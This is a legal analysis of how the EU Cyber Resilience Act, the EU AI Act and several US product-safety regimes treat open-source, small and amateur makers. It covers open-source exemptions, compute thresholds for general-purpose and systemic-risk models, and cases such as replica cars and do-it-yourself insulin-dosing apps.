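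A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must also report it to the component's maintainers and, where appropriate, share its fix. It does not have to persuade them to accept the fix, according to Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the March draft. Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the July guidance, the manufacturer need not report the vulnerability if it can confirm that the maintainers already know about it, or if the component no longer has a maintainer. These exceptions should spare volunteers some of the duplicate reports that a flaw like the one in Log4j would otherwise produce.

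Companies also have a practical reason to contribute fixes. As the news site LWN points out, a company that keeps a fix to itself has to maintain its own version of the component. But the Act does not oblige manufacturers to pay the people whose free code they use. It only allows the Commission to set up voluntary security attestation programmes, in which a manufacturer could pay for a check of an open-source component.

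If the Act had applied in 2021, the volunteers who wrote Log4j would have had no duties under it. The Apache Software Foundation would very probably have been a steward, and its reporting duties would have depended on how involved it was in development. A manufacturer would have had to send a warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers had exploited the Log4j flaw in its own product. If the product contained Log4j but attackers could not reach that component, reporting would have been voluntary.

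### Relief for small manufacturers

The Act has no size threshold for manufacturers. A one-person business that sells a connected lamp must meet the same security requirements as a multinational and gets only procedural relief for its size. Under Article 64(10), authorities cannot fine micro and small enterprises for missing the 24-hour deadline for an early warning. Those firms still have to send the warning, and they can be fined for missing the 72-hour notification deadline.

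The Act also provides for simplified technical documentation for micro and small enterprises and lower assessment fees for small and medium-sized ones. The Commission wrote its guidance with small firms in mind. None of these measures shortens how long a small firm must fix vulnerabilities, and for a cheap product that work may be the largest cost.

Article 32(5) gives commercial open-source software separate relief, whatever the size of its maker. Makers of "important" open-source products can use the self-assessment procedure for ordinary products if they publish the technical documentation. For example, a company selling an open-source firewall can do its own assessment instead of using the outside assessor required for a closed one. This is probably because outsiders can inspect the code, although the Act does not require anyone to do so.

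Many developers and firms still seem unprepared. The Linux Foundation's *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness Report* (2026) found that awareness of the Act had stagnated. The report is based on 843 responses and a security analysis of more than 12,000 open-source projects.

### A hobby library, a foundation project and a paid edition

Suppose the company's electric blanket now connects to a phone. The volunteer who publishes a free library for reading temperature sensors controls the library and earns nothing from it, so the Act gives her no duties. That remains true if she adds a donation link, or if the blanket company pays her to write a feature that she then publishes for everyone. If she starts giving current releases only to donors, she becomes a manufacturer. Her legal form also matters, because if she sets up a company to maintain the library for commercial users, that company may be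 a steward even if it earns nothing.

In all these versions, the blanket's manufacturer must exercise due diligence on the library and address its vulnerabilities. The liability directive separately determines who must pay compensation if the blanket burns someone.

Now suppose that a non-profit foundation hosts the library and provides the servers, while volunteers write the code. Manufacturers use the library and fund it regularly. The foundation is a steward and must have a security policy. If intruders break into its servers and tamper with a release, it must report the incident. If attackers exploit an ordinary bug in the library, it does not have to report the attack, although the European Commission's March draft encourages it to consider doing so. If the foundation hires engineers to review code and fix vulnerabilities, it must report those attacks too. Doing more for security therefore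 gives the foundation more duties, but it cannot be fined for breaching them.

Greenbone, for example, sells security products under the name OPENVAS and also supports free OPENVAS community projects. It describes itself as the manufacturer of the commercial products and the steward of the community projects.

The guidance treats free and paid editions as separate products even if their code is almost identical. A company must fix vulnerabilities in its paid edition throughout the support period, but the Act sets no such period for its free one. A fix for one edition will often reach the other, since maintaining two different versions is expensive. If an individual publishes both editions, the free one falls outside the Act entirely.

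A paid edition can also lose the benefit of Article 32(5). If the company shares part of that edition's source code only with customers, the edition is not open source under the Act, even if the free edition is.

### Whether a file of model weights is software

Article 3 of the Act limits software to computer code, according to the text reproduced in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act*. The European Commission's March draft explains that computer code generally means instructions that a processor executes directly or instructions written in a programming language. A file of model weights normally contains neither, so on a literal reading the file alone is data and not software.

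On the other side, some older file formats for weights can contain instructions that run when a user opens the file, and files with such instructions include code in the ordinary sense. The March draft also treats a printer and its separately downloaded drivers as one product, because the printer cannot do its job without them. By the same reasoning, weights that a program needs to work could be part of that program. This argument is stronger for weights released with the program than for weights released alone, because the draft's example concerns a device and software rather than software and data.

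The March draft guidance leaves the question open and has no section on AI models. Orrick reports that the Commission may issue later guidance on how the Act interacts with the AI Act, but that guidance might not settle the definition of software either.

Even if weights count as software, an open-weight model may not count as open source. A licence that forbids some uses may disqualify it, and it is unclear what the "source code" of a set of weights would be.

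Whether a model qualifies as open source could matter more for a company than whether it charges for the model. If the model qualifies and the company does not monetise it, the company is at most a steward and does not face fines. If the model does not qualify, the ordinary test of commercial activity applies, and a company that gives the model away as part of its business could be a manufacturer. The result is unclear for a company that publishes an open-source model to attract customers to a paid cloud service. In the March draft's examples of free apps that count as commercial, users buy the other goods or services through the app itself. The AI Act has its own monetisation test, so the answer under that Act may differ.

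Under the Act, a company that sells a connected toy containing an AI model must assess and manage the security risks of the whole toy, whether or not the model's weights are open. The Act also covers a desktop program that runs a small model on the customer's computer. It generally doesn't cover a model that people use only through a browser, even a far more capable one, because it applies to products supplied to users and largely leaves remote services to other laws.

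## Small and amateur makers in US product safety law

Like the Cyber Resilience Act, the main US law on children's products gives small makers an easier way to prove compliance but leaves the safety rules in place. US rules on cars and aircraft sometimes go further and waive safety standards, but then limit how many vehicles a firm may build or how the owner may use the aircraft. For medical software, the need for official review depends on whether someone distributes the product commercially, not on the maker's size.

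### Small-batch makers of children's products

Under the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, a company that makes a children's product must normally have samples tested by an accredited outside laboratory, then certify that the product meets the safety rules, before selling it. The laboratory's fee does not depend on how many toys the company sells, so testing costs the smallest firms the most per toy. In 2011 Congress added relief for "small batch manufacturers".

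A firm qualifies as a small batch manufacturer in 2026 if its revenue from consumer products was no more than $1,480,296 in the previous calendar year, according to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's (CPSC) *Small Batch Manufacturer's Registry Information*. The relief covers a product only if the firm made no more than 7,500 units of it that year. The statute, available on govinfo, set the revenue limit at $1 million, adjusted for inflation, and the unit limit is fixed. Revenue from companies under common control counts too, so a large toy company cannot qualify by moving one product into a small subsidiary. According to CPSC, a small importer qualifies only if the foreign factory also meets both limits. Firms must register every year.

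The relief depends on the hazard. CPSC's *Small Batch Manufacturers and Third Party Testing* divides the safety rules into two groups. Group A rules, which cover lead paint, cribs, pacifiers, small parts, children's metal jewellery, baby bouncers and walkers, and other durable products for infants and toddlers, always require testing by an accredited laboratory. For every other rule, the maker can run its own tests, use a laboratory without CPSC accreditation or rely on a supplier's written assurance.

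Suppose a woodworker makes painted toy cars with plastic wheels for toddlers. An accredited laboratory must test the paint for lead and check that no small part can come off and choke a child. For the limit on lead in the plastic, a written assurance from the wheels' supplier may be enough without a laboratory test. CPSC tells small makers that this relief "is not an exemption to any applicable requirements", so the cars must still meet every safety rule that applies to mass-produced toys. The woodworker must also issue a certificate and attach a tracking label.

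The statute requires the Commission to exempt small-batch makers entirely from outside testing for a rule if it finds that no alternative test is available or affordable. But CPSC tells makers in its guidance to go to an accredited laboratory if they cannot use any of the alternatives. Makers exempted under the statute would still have to comply with the safety rule. The Commission must also end the relief if it finds, after a hearing, that full testing is reasonably necessary to protect health or safety.

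Congress probably excluded the Group A products, however small the maker, because a mistake in one can kill or permanently harm a small child. The statute also exempts ordinary books from third-party testing, whatever the publisher's size, unless they are for children aged three or under or double as toys.

### Replica cars

In 2015, Congress created a waiver of safety standards for small car makers that build new cars in the style of old ones. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, put it into effect seven years later. Under NHTSA's *Vehicle Identification Number (VIN) Requirements* (2022), these replicas are exempt from federal safety standards for vehicles but not from those for vehicle equipment. A firm may therefore sell a new 1930s-style roadster without airbags, but its tyres and seat belts must meet current standards.

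Three limits keep the waiver narrow:

- The firm and any parent or subsidiary may build no more than 5,000 vehicles a year worldwide, according to the definitions on eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.
- The firm may build no more than 325 replicas a year.
- Each replica must resemble a production vehicle from at least 25 years ago, as the car-parts trade group's magazine SEMA News (2022) explains.

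The firm must register and certify that it will stay within its limit. According to a copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile, makers under common ownership share a single limit of 325, so owners cannot raise it by splitting a firm.

The waiver probably exists because replicas could not be made without it. A car with a 1930s body could hardly pass modern crash tests and still look like the original, and a firm that sells 300 cars a year can't spread the cost of destroying several in tests. The EU excludes antiques from its general safety law based on a similar view of what buyers can expect. But buyers of antiques mostly endanger themselves, while a replica also endangers passengers and other road users who didn't choose the car.

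The annual limit of 325 applies to each maker, not to all replica makers combined, so forty registered firms could together sell 13,000 exempt cars a year.

### Amateur-built aircraft

A factory-built aircraft normally needs a design that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved. People who build their own aircraft can avoid that process. The FAA's *Amateur-Built Aircraft* quotes the legal definition, which requires that the major portion of the aircraft be built by people who took on the project "solely for their own education or recreation". The FAA interprets "major portion" as more than half, which hobbyists call the 51% rule. The Experimental Aircraft Association's page *Hands, Mind, and Heart* applies the rule to both making the parts and assembling them.

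The test depends on the builder's labour and motive, regardless of wealth. A billionaire who spends years building an aircraft in a private hangar qualifies, but a mechanic who builds the same aircraft alone to sell to a customer does not.

The builder keeps a log of the work and signs a notarised statement of eligibility. The FAA then inspects the aircraft and issues a special airworthiness certificate with operating limits, according to its *AC 20-27G* (2009). The limits are strict during flight testing, when the builder has to show that the aircraft can fly safely. The FAA loosens them if the tests succeed, according to its *Airworthiness Certification for Amateur-Built Aircraft*. The owner still cannot use the aircraft for commercial passenger flights, according to *What Is a Kit-Built Aircraft and How Is It Registered*, from the aviation site Tail Number Lookup. The limits are part of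 the aircraft's certificate, so selling the aircraft does not remove them.

Kits make the rule harder to apply. A company can design an aircraft, make many of its parts and sell them to hundreds of customers, each of whom becomes an amateur builder. The FAA checks whether a kit leaves more than half the work to the buyer, but its *Amateur-Built Aircraft Kits* stresses that the agency does not approve kits or their manufacturers. Some builders also pay professionals to help. If the professionals do most of the work, the result is in effect a commercially built aircraft without design approval.

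In 2006 the FAA set up a committee on this problem, with members from kit companies and the commercial centres that help builders. The committee found that the agency's procedures for evaluating kits were inadequate and that staff applied them inconsistently, according to a notice from the FAA (2008). So officials had trouble deciding who had built an aircraft even though the threshold was numerical.

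### Do-it-yourself insulin dosing

The closest match to an open-source release is software that people with type 1 diabetes use to control their insulin doses. Their bodies make little or no insulin, a hormone that lowers blood sugar. Too little insulin is dangerous over time, and too much can cause unconsciousness or death within hours. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin measures blood sugar, a program predicts how it will change, and a pump adjusts the dose.

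Patients and their relatives began writing such programs in the 2010s because they thought companies were moving too slowly. Nate Racklyeft, a software engineer, wrote the original Loop app and published the code. Users of Loop and similar apps download the code, build the app themselves from detailed instructions, and connect it to a pump and sensor they already own. More than 1,000 patients had built such systems by 2018, according to Endocrine Today's *As DIY ‘loopers’ reinvent artificial pancreas, endocrinologists confront safety, liability concerns* (2018). There are now tens of thousands of users worldwide, according to *The Clinician's Guide to Understanding Open Source AID Systems* from ADCES, an association of diabetes educators.

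In an early study of 20 users, described in Endocrine Today, blood sugar stayed in the target range 82.2% of the time after they adopted one of these systems, up from 75.8% before, and dangerously low readings at night became less common. But Dana Lewis, a founder of the movement, led the study, and people who choose to build a medical device are probably more careful with it than the average patient.

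The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had reservations about the home-built systems. Courtney Lias, then a senior official there, told Endocrine Today that nobody had systematically evaluated them, so nobody knew all the ways they could fail. She also said patients should not feel they had to resort to unapproved devices, and that the agency was working to make approved systems available sooner.

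In May 2019 the FDA issued a warning after a patient who had combined an illegally marketed sensor with an unauthorised dosing system had an insulin overdose that needed medical attention. The agency accused companies of illegally marketing devices and components. It did not accuse patients who built their own systems of breaking the law, but advised them to use only devices it had reviewed. Three groups of open-source developers replied that the overdose had happened outside the United States, according to the medical journal AJMC.

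The legal difference is probably distribution. Companies must notify the FDA before they put a device into "commercial distribution", which the eCFR definitions limit to devices held or offered for sale. A patient who builds an app for private use offers nothing for sale. The article *Patient, study thyself* concludes that such patients "appear exempt from regulation", but this is not an FDA ruling.

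### The version the FDA cleared

Tidepool, a non-profit, took the public Loop code through FDA review. It hired some of the people who had worked on Loop, added regulatory controls and helped recruit more than 1,000 users of the home-built app for a study, according to MedTech Dive. Two charities contributed $6 million. Tidepool applied in December 2020, and the FDA cleared the app in January 2023 after a 767-day review, according to database entry *K203689*.

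The clearance covered prescription use by people aged six and over with type 1 diabetes. *Open Source Automated Insulin Delivery* (Downey, Quigley and colleagues, 2023) reports that Tidepool had to supply clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness, and that other open-source dosing programs would face the same requirement. The app needed review even though it had open-source origins and Tidepool was a non-profit.

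The FDA made the process more flexible when it began reviewing sensors, pumps and dosing programs separately, so that a company no longer had to resubmit a whole system when one part changed, according to the Digital Medicine Society's *Tidepool's Regulatory Journey*. No compatible pump was available when the FDA cleared Tidepool's app. Sequel Med Tech now sells the app under licence as twiist Loop, according to Tidepool.

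Patients can still build the original app from public code by following a set of instructions, although it is subject to an FDA warning. The app is closely related to the reviewed product that other patients can get by prescription.

### Limits on exposure

The table compares the relief in each case.

| Product | Who gets relief | What they can skip | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's products | Firms with low revenue | Some outside tests | 7,500 units of a product a year |
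| Replica cars | Firms that build few vehicles | Safety standards for vehicles | 325 replicas a year |
| Amateur-built aircraft | People who do most of the building | Design approval | Operating limits |
| Home-built insulin app | Patients who build their own, on one reading | FDA review | No formal limit |
| Tidepool's insulin app | Nobody | Nothing | Prescription and approved uses |

Only the relief for children's products is purely procedural. The law exempts replica makers and amateur aircraft builders from substantive requirements, but limits exposure by capping production of replicas and restricting flights of amateur-built aircraft.

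A cap on units limits how many people one maker's mistake can affect. If a defect injures one user in 1,000, a product with 7,500 users will injure seven or eight people, and one with 50,000 users will injure about 50. The cap does not reduce the risk to each buyer.

Revenue is a poor substitute for a count of units. A firm that sells a single children's product for less than about $197 reaches 7,500 units before it reaches the revenue limit. At $10 each, 7,500 toys bring in $75,000. Under a revenue threshold alone, the firm could sell almost 150,000 of these toys before it lost its relief. California and New York also apply revenue thresholds to AI developers. Free software would never reach a revenue threshold, however many people used it.

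But a cap on units is hard to apply to public code, because someone who publishes a program cannot stop other people from copying it the way a car maker can stop production after the 325th replica. The insulin apps spread without a cap, and the main limit on their use has been the effort of building them. Jeremy Pettus, an endocrinologist who built his own system, described that work to Endocrine Today as "almost a built-in safety mechanism", because nobody would start using the app by accident.

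Having users assemble their own insulin-dosing system is a weaker check than the 51% rule for aircraft. The diabetes educators' guide says users don't need advanced coding skills and can follow step-by-step instructions to load prebuilt software. They take responsibility for assembling the system without necessarily understanding how it calculates a dose.

The person who assembles the system also isn't always the person at risk. Parents build insulin systems for their children, and researchers quoted in Endocrine Today warn that a parent or partner who builds one for someone else could become liable. Dickson, Bell and colleagues (2021), in *#WeAreNotWaiting DIY artificial pancreas systems and challenges for the law*, found it unclear under UK law who would be liable if a system failed. In the United States, a firm that sells toys or replica cars is a commercial seller and can face strict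 liability despite its regulatory relief. A volunteer who publishes dosing code for free is probably not a commercial seller, so an injured patient may be unable to claim against anyone without proving negligence.

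## The EU AI Act: the open-source exemption and the limit of 10^25 operations

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models. A model is the trained component. A system is what people use, such as a chatbot with its interface and filters, or a program that ranks job applicants. Each set of rules has its own open-source exemption. Both exemptions depend on the licence. The one for systems also depends on what the system does, while the one for models also depends on what the developer publishes and charges for, and on how capable the model is.

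### Open-source AI systems

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems that developers release under an open-source licence, except for prohibited systems, high-risk systems and those subject to the transparency duties in Article 50. An open-source program that sorts holiday photos is exempt. If a company releases an open-source program for ranking job applicants, the Act still applies, because hiring is one of the uses it lists as high-risk.

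These exceptions make sense given whom the rules protect. A rejected applicant never accepted the program's licence and gains little from being able to read its code. If an open licence were enough to escape a prohibition, anyone could promote social scoring to governments by publishing software for it. The transparency duties require, among other things, that people know when they are talking to a machine and that generated images carry a machine-readable mark. People need that information whatever licence the developer chose.

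The high-risk exception has had little practical effect so far. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as many medical devices.

The Omnibus also added prohibitions that have applied since 2 December 2026. Developers may not market a system intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems with other purposes if such output is foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification" and the developer has not taken reasonable safety measures.

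Open-source image generators are not exempt from this ban, but under the preamble, developers' measures to correct later misuse have to be reasonable given how they released the system. The preamble mentions open-source releases as an example. Unlike a company that runs a generator on its own servers, a developer that has published the weights cannot block an abusive user, so it has to rely mostly on measures built into the model, such as removing harmful material from the training data. It is unclear whether a short round of fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals would count as a significant modification.

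A narrower open-source exemption applies to companies that supply components for high-risk systems. Article 25(4) requires these suppliers to agree in writing what information and technical help they will provide. Developers who publish tools and components under an open licence are exempt, unless they are publishing a general-purpose AI model. Developers whose models can be downloaded anonymously may find the requirement hard to meet, because they may not know that a high-risk system uses their model.

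### Which models the rules cover

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many systems. The definition sets no numerical threshold, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add one. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

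Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers typically use about this much computing to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, a short piece of text. Training a billion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^23 operations.

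The figure is only an indication. A model trained with 10^24 operations solely to transcribe speech, or solely to play chess, exceeds it but is too narrow to be general-purpose. In exceptional cases, a model below the figure can qualify because it is unusually versatile.

The Commission changed the figure it had proposed during consultation. Several of its example models were trained with fewer than 10^23 operations, but the Commission decided that they were not typical of the models the Act should cover because they came from academic groups and research non-profits. The compute threshold therefore excludes many researchers, although it does not refer to them explicitly.

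Like the EU's product laws, the Act covers only commercial supply. Its preamble excludes people who develop models for non-professional or scientific research purposes from the duties that apply to models. A company that uploads weights to a public repository as part of its business is covered and remains responsible for the model, even though someone else hosts the file.

The Act calls the person or organisation responsible for a model its provider. A developer outside the EU can avoid this responsibility by clearly excluding use of its model in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider.

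### What an open-source model is exempt from

Article 53 places four duties on providers of general-purpose models, and an open-source release removes two of them. The provider does not have to maintain technical documentation for the authorities on how it trained and tested the model and how the model performed in evaluations. It also does not have to prepare documentation for companies that want to build the model into their own systems.

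Article 54 requires developers based outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU whom the authorities can contact. Open-source developers are also exempt from this duty. This may be the most useful part of the exemption for a small laboratory in Canada or Korea, which would otherwise have to find and pay a representative before releasing its model in Europe.

The two remaining duties concern training data. *Article 53* requires the developer to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, in particular, for identifying and respecting rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. The developer must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training, using a template from the AI Office, the European Commission department that enforces the model rules.

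The European Commission says these duties remain because publishing a model under an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer dealt with copyright.

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Exempt | Applies |
| Documentation for companies using the model | Exempt | Applies |
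| EU representative, for developers outside the EU | Exempt | Applies |
| Copyright policy | Applies | Applies |
| Public summary of training content | Applies | Applies |
| Notification, risk assessment, incident reporting, security | Does not apply | Applies |

Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They don't have to retrain these models if they cannot undo past actions. If information about the training data is missing, they must disclose and justify the gap in the copyright policy and the summary.

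### The conditions for the model exemption

The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The licence can require users to credit the developer or to share modified versions under the same terms. The developer may verify users' identities for security reasons, but may not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin.

The guidelines are less clear about restrictions on use. One paragraph allows only conditions about attribution and sharing on the same terms, but a later one also allows proportionate safety restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A licence that forbids using a model to develop biological weapons would probably qualify under the guidelines, but it would not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, which allows no limits on use.

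The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. At a minimum, this information must cover the kinds of input and output the model handles, what it can and can't do, and the tools or instructions people need to build it into a system. The developer is exempt from preparing documentation for other companies, but must still publish some of the same information. It can keep the training data and training code private.

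Finally, the developer must not monetise the model. The European Commission counts charging for access as monetisation, along with compulsory support contracts and hosting the model only on a website that shows paid advertisements. Collecting personal data as a condition of access also counts, unless the developer uses the data strictly for the model's security and gains nothing commercially from it.

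There is an exception for transactions between microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. A four-person microenterprise could therefore charge another microenterprise for an openly licensed model and keep the exemption, but it would lose the exemption if it charged a bank.

### Research licences, user caps and paid services

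Suppose a company publishes a model's weights for academic research only and asks businesses to buy a licence. The model would not qualify for the exemption, even if the company also published the training data. It fails the licence test because the guidelines rule out research-only and non-commercial restrictions. It also fails the monetisation test because offering free academic use alongside paid commercial use counts as monetisation.

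Meta's licence for its Llama models is more permissive. Most people can use, modify and share the weights free of charge, including for business. But a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must ask for a separate licence. Although only a handful of companies are that large, the guidelines list "usage restrictions triggered by user scale thresholds" among the terms that disqualify a licence, so a Llama model released under these terms does not qualify. Meta's terms for Llama 4 also withhold rights from people and companies based in the EU, which conflicts with the requirement that anyone may access the model.

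The user cap shows how strict the licence test is. A small European firm that downloads a Llama model has almost the same freedom in practice as it would under a fully open licence, yet Meta gets no exemption. A reason for this strictness is that the cap keeps the model away from Meta's largest competitors, which serves Meta's business interests and has nothing to do with safety.

Under the guidelines, a company that publishes weights under a standard open-source licence can keep the exemption while selling access to the same model on its own servers. This is allowed because the paid service is optional and the free model works without it. The company can also sell a premium version with more features. It would lose the exemption if it moved the only copy of the weights to a platform that charges for access.

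The Act's preamble is harder to reconcile with this business model. It counts technical support and other services related to a model, including those provided through a software platform, as monetisation, and does not clearly exclude optional services. The guidelines therefore seem more permissive than the text they interpret. The Court of Justice could take a stricter view, although the preamble is not binding either. The Commission's reading is closer to how the Cyber Resilience Act treats support sold separately.

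### How the exemption ends at systemic risk

The open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that developers of such models must notify the Commission and take steps to make them safe and secure, even if the models are open source. Under Article 55, they must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Protecting the weights from theft achieves little after an open release, though it makes sense before one.

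A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the indicative line for general-purpose models. By the same rule of thumb, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would be right at the threshold.

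Besides the main training run, developers must count fine-tuning and the computing they use to generate private synthetic data toward the total. If they generate 100 samples and keep the best ten, all 100 count. They can leave out safety testing, failed experiments and public synthetic data.

They can also leave out the computing used to train a larger "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. A laboratory can therefore train a large private model and distil much of its ability into a small one that stays below 10^25 operations. The computing used to generate private data for the small model still counts towards its total. If the small model is open-weight, it can then keep the open-source exemption, unless the Commission intervenes.

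#### Notification

The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. Because developers plan large training runs in advance, the duty can arise before training begins. The notification includes the estimated number of operations and how the developer calculated it. The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%.

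Operations that a provider uses to improve a model after release count towards the same total, so a developer near the limit has to keep counting. If a laboratory releases an open model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and then uses another 2 × 10^24 to improve it, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^25 and the exemption ends.

#### Contesting the presumption

A developer can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, but it has to supply the evidence, such as benchmark results or forecasts. The duties continue to apply while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept safety measures as an argument, because in its view a model with safeguards still has systemic risks that someone must manage.

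This procedure may become more important with time because the Commission's standard for high-impact capabilities rises as the best models improve. A model trained with slightly more than 10^25 operations might have been close to the frontier in 2024 and far behind it two years later. Its developer would then have a good argument for regaining the exemption. A developer whose argument the Commission accepts must notify it again if the relevant facts change substantially.

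#### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 operations, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market. For an open-weight model, that number may be impossible to determine because people can copy the file without registering, so the Commission would probably have to rely more on the model's capabilities.

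A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but needs new reasons that have arisen since the decision.

#### Changing the figure

The Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 threshold and add other indicators through a delegated act, without a new law. The European Parliament or the Council, where national governments are represented, can block the act within three months. The Digital Omnibus kept the Commission's power and did not change the threshold. Some open-weight models would regain the exemption if the threshold rose or lose it if the threshold fell.

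### Fine-tuning someone else's model

Thousands of people fine-tune open-weight models, and treating each of them as a provider would make little sense. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used for the original model. The European Commission expects a modification of that size to change the model's abilities or risks significantly. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach this threshold.

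Suppose a laboratory publishes an open model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations, so the threshold for modifiers is 2 × 10^24. The table shows how this threshold applies to three companies that fine-tune the model.

| Operations added | Share of the original | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^22 | 0.8% | About 6.1 × 10^24 | Not a provider |
| 2.5 × 10^24 | 42% | 8.5 × 10^24 | Provider; open-source exemption available |
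| 5 × 10^24 | 83% | 1.1 × 10^25 | Provider; presumed systemic risk |

The company in the second row has obligations only for its own changes. If it releases the modified model under an open licence and meets the other conditions, it needs a copyright policy and a training summary for the data it added, but no technical documentation. The result in the third row is an inference from the Commission's counting rules, which include the computing used to produce existing weights in the new model's total.

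If the original model has systemic risk, anyone who exceeds the one-third threshold becomes the provider of another model with systemic risk and must notify the Commission.

If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate how much computing the original developer used, the guidelines replace that figure with the relevant legal threshold. For a model without systemic risk, the limit for becoming a provider is then a third of 10^23 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^22. The company in the first row would be a provider under this limit, even though it changed the model only slightly. For a model with systemic risk, the limit is about 3.3 × 10^24.

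A developer that keeps its training details secret can therefore create duties for people who modify its model. Modifiers usually need the number of parameters and the amount of training data to estimate how many operations the original training used. They can see the number of parameters in an open-weight model, but the developer may not have disclosed the amount of data. An open-source developer can prevent this problem by publishing the total number of operations.

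### Whether the exemption rewards partial openness

A developer can qualify for the exemption while keeping its training code, data and evaluation results private. A university group that publishes everything gets the same legal relief as a company that publishes weights with a short manual. Critics could argue that the exemption encourages open washing, because the law gives developers no reason to publish the parts that are hardest to share.

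The charge is most convincing for the technical documentation, which would describe the training process and test results. Nobody can reconstruct these from the weights, so the exemption removes the duty to record some of the information that a partial release leaves out.

The Act's preamble justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models support research and economic growth, and that publishing the weights together with information about architecture and use ensures a high level of transparency. The transparency argument holds for companies that want to build on a model, because they can inspect and test it themselves, but it doesn't explain why an authority should have less information about how the developer trained the model.

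A stronger reply is that the exemption is narrow. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because an open release may reveal little about either. They are excused from preparing technical documentation, but this would go only to the authorities, and only on request, so the public loses nothing that the Act would otherwise have given it. The Commission can still ask an exempt developer for information, although the developer may not have kept good records.

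If the law demanded full openness and offered nothing for releasing weights alone, some developers might release less. Many cannot legally publish all their data, and many companies regard their training methods as trade secrets. The effect is probably small, though, because saving the cost of some paperwork and a representative is unlikely to decide whether a large company gives away a model that was expensive to train.

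Partial openness does not exempt the most capable models from their safety duties, which makes the charge less serious. The exemption's main weakness is between 10^23 and 10^25 operations, where distillation and better training methods can produce capable models that authorities know little about.

### Relief for small and mid-sized firms

The Act gives smaller firms relief mainly in its rules for high-risk systems. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) have fewer than 250 staff and either an annual turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. The Digital Omnibus extended several of their benefits to "small mid-caps", which are larger than SMEs but have fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

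Both groups get procedural relief. They can use a simplified form for technical documentation, which the outside bodies that check high-risk systems must accept. They also get priority access to the AI Office's regulatory sandbox, a programme for developing and testing systems under supervision. SMEs with no partner or linked enterprises can follow simplified rules for parts of their quality management system, which only microenterprises could do before the Omnibus.

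The Omnibus also lowered the maximum fines for mid-caps. For most breaches of the rules on AI systems, a large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For SMEs the limit was already the lower of the two, and the Omnibus extended this to mid-caps. A mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million therefore faces a maximum fine of €3 million instead of €15 million. For prohibited practices, mid-caps still face the higher limit.

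Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Omnibus changes are "more cosmetic than real" and mainly gave the EU more time. The postponement may help small firms that sell high-risk systems more than the simplified forms do.

Small developers of general-purpose models get much less relief than small providers of AI systems. The Omnibus did not amend the model developers' substantive duties or the article on their fines. The Act's preamble calls for simplified ways for SMEs to comply, but the duties have no threshold based on revenue or staff. A start-up with a turnover of €4 million faces a maximum fine of €15 million under the model rules, compared with €120,000 for most breaches involving an AI system. Fines must be proportionate, so the Commission is unlikely to go near the maximum for a minor breach.

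In its guidelines, the European Commission promises "particular consideration" for companies that had not released a model with systemic risk before August 2025. But a ten-person laboratory that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations has the same duties as the largest developers.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate models, require safety measures, order a recall and impose fines. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff shortly before these powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

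Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, and the Commission expects to send more requests for information to developers that do not follow one. Developers that followed formal technical standards would be legally presumed to comply, but the Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing.

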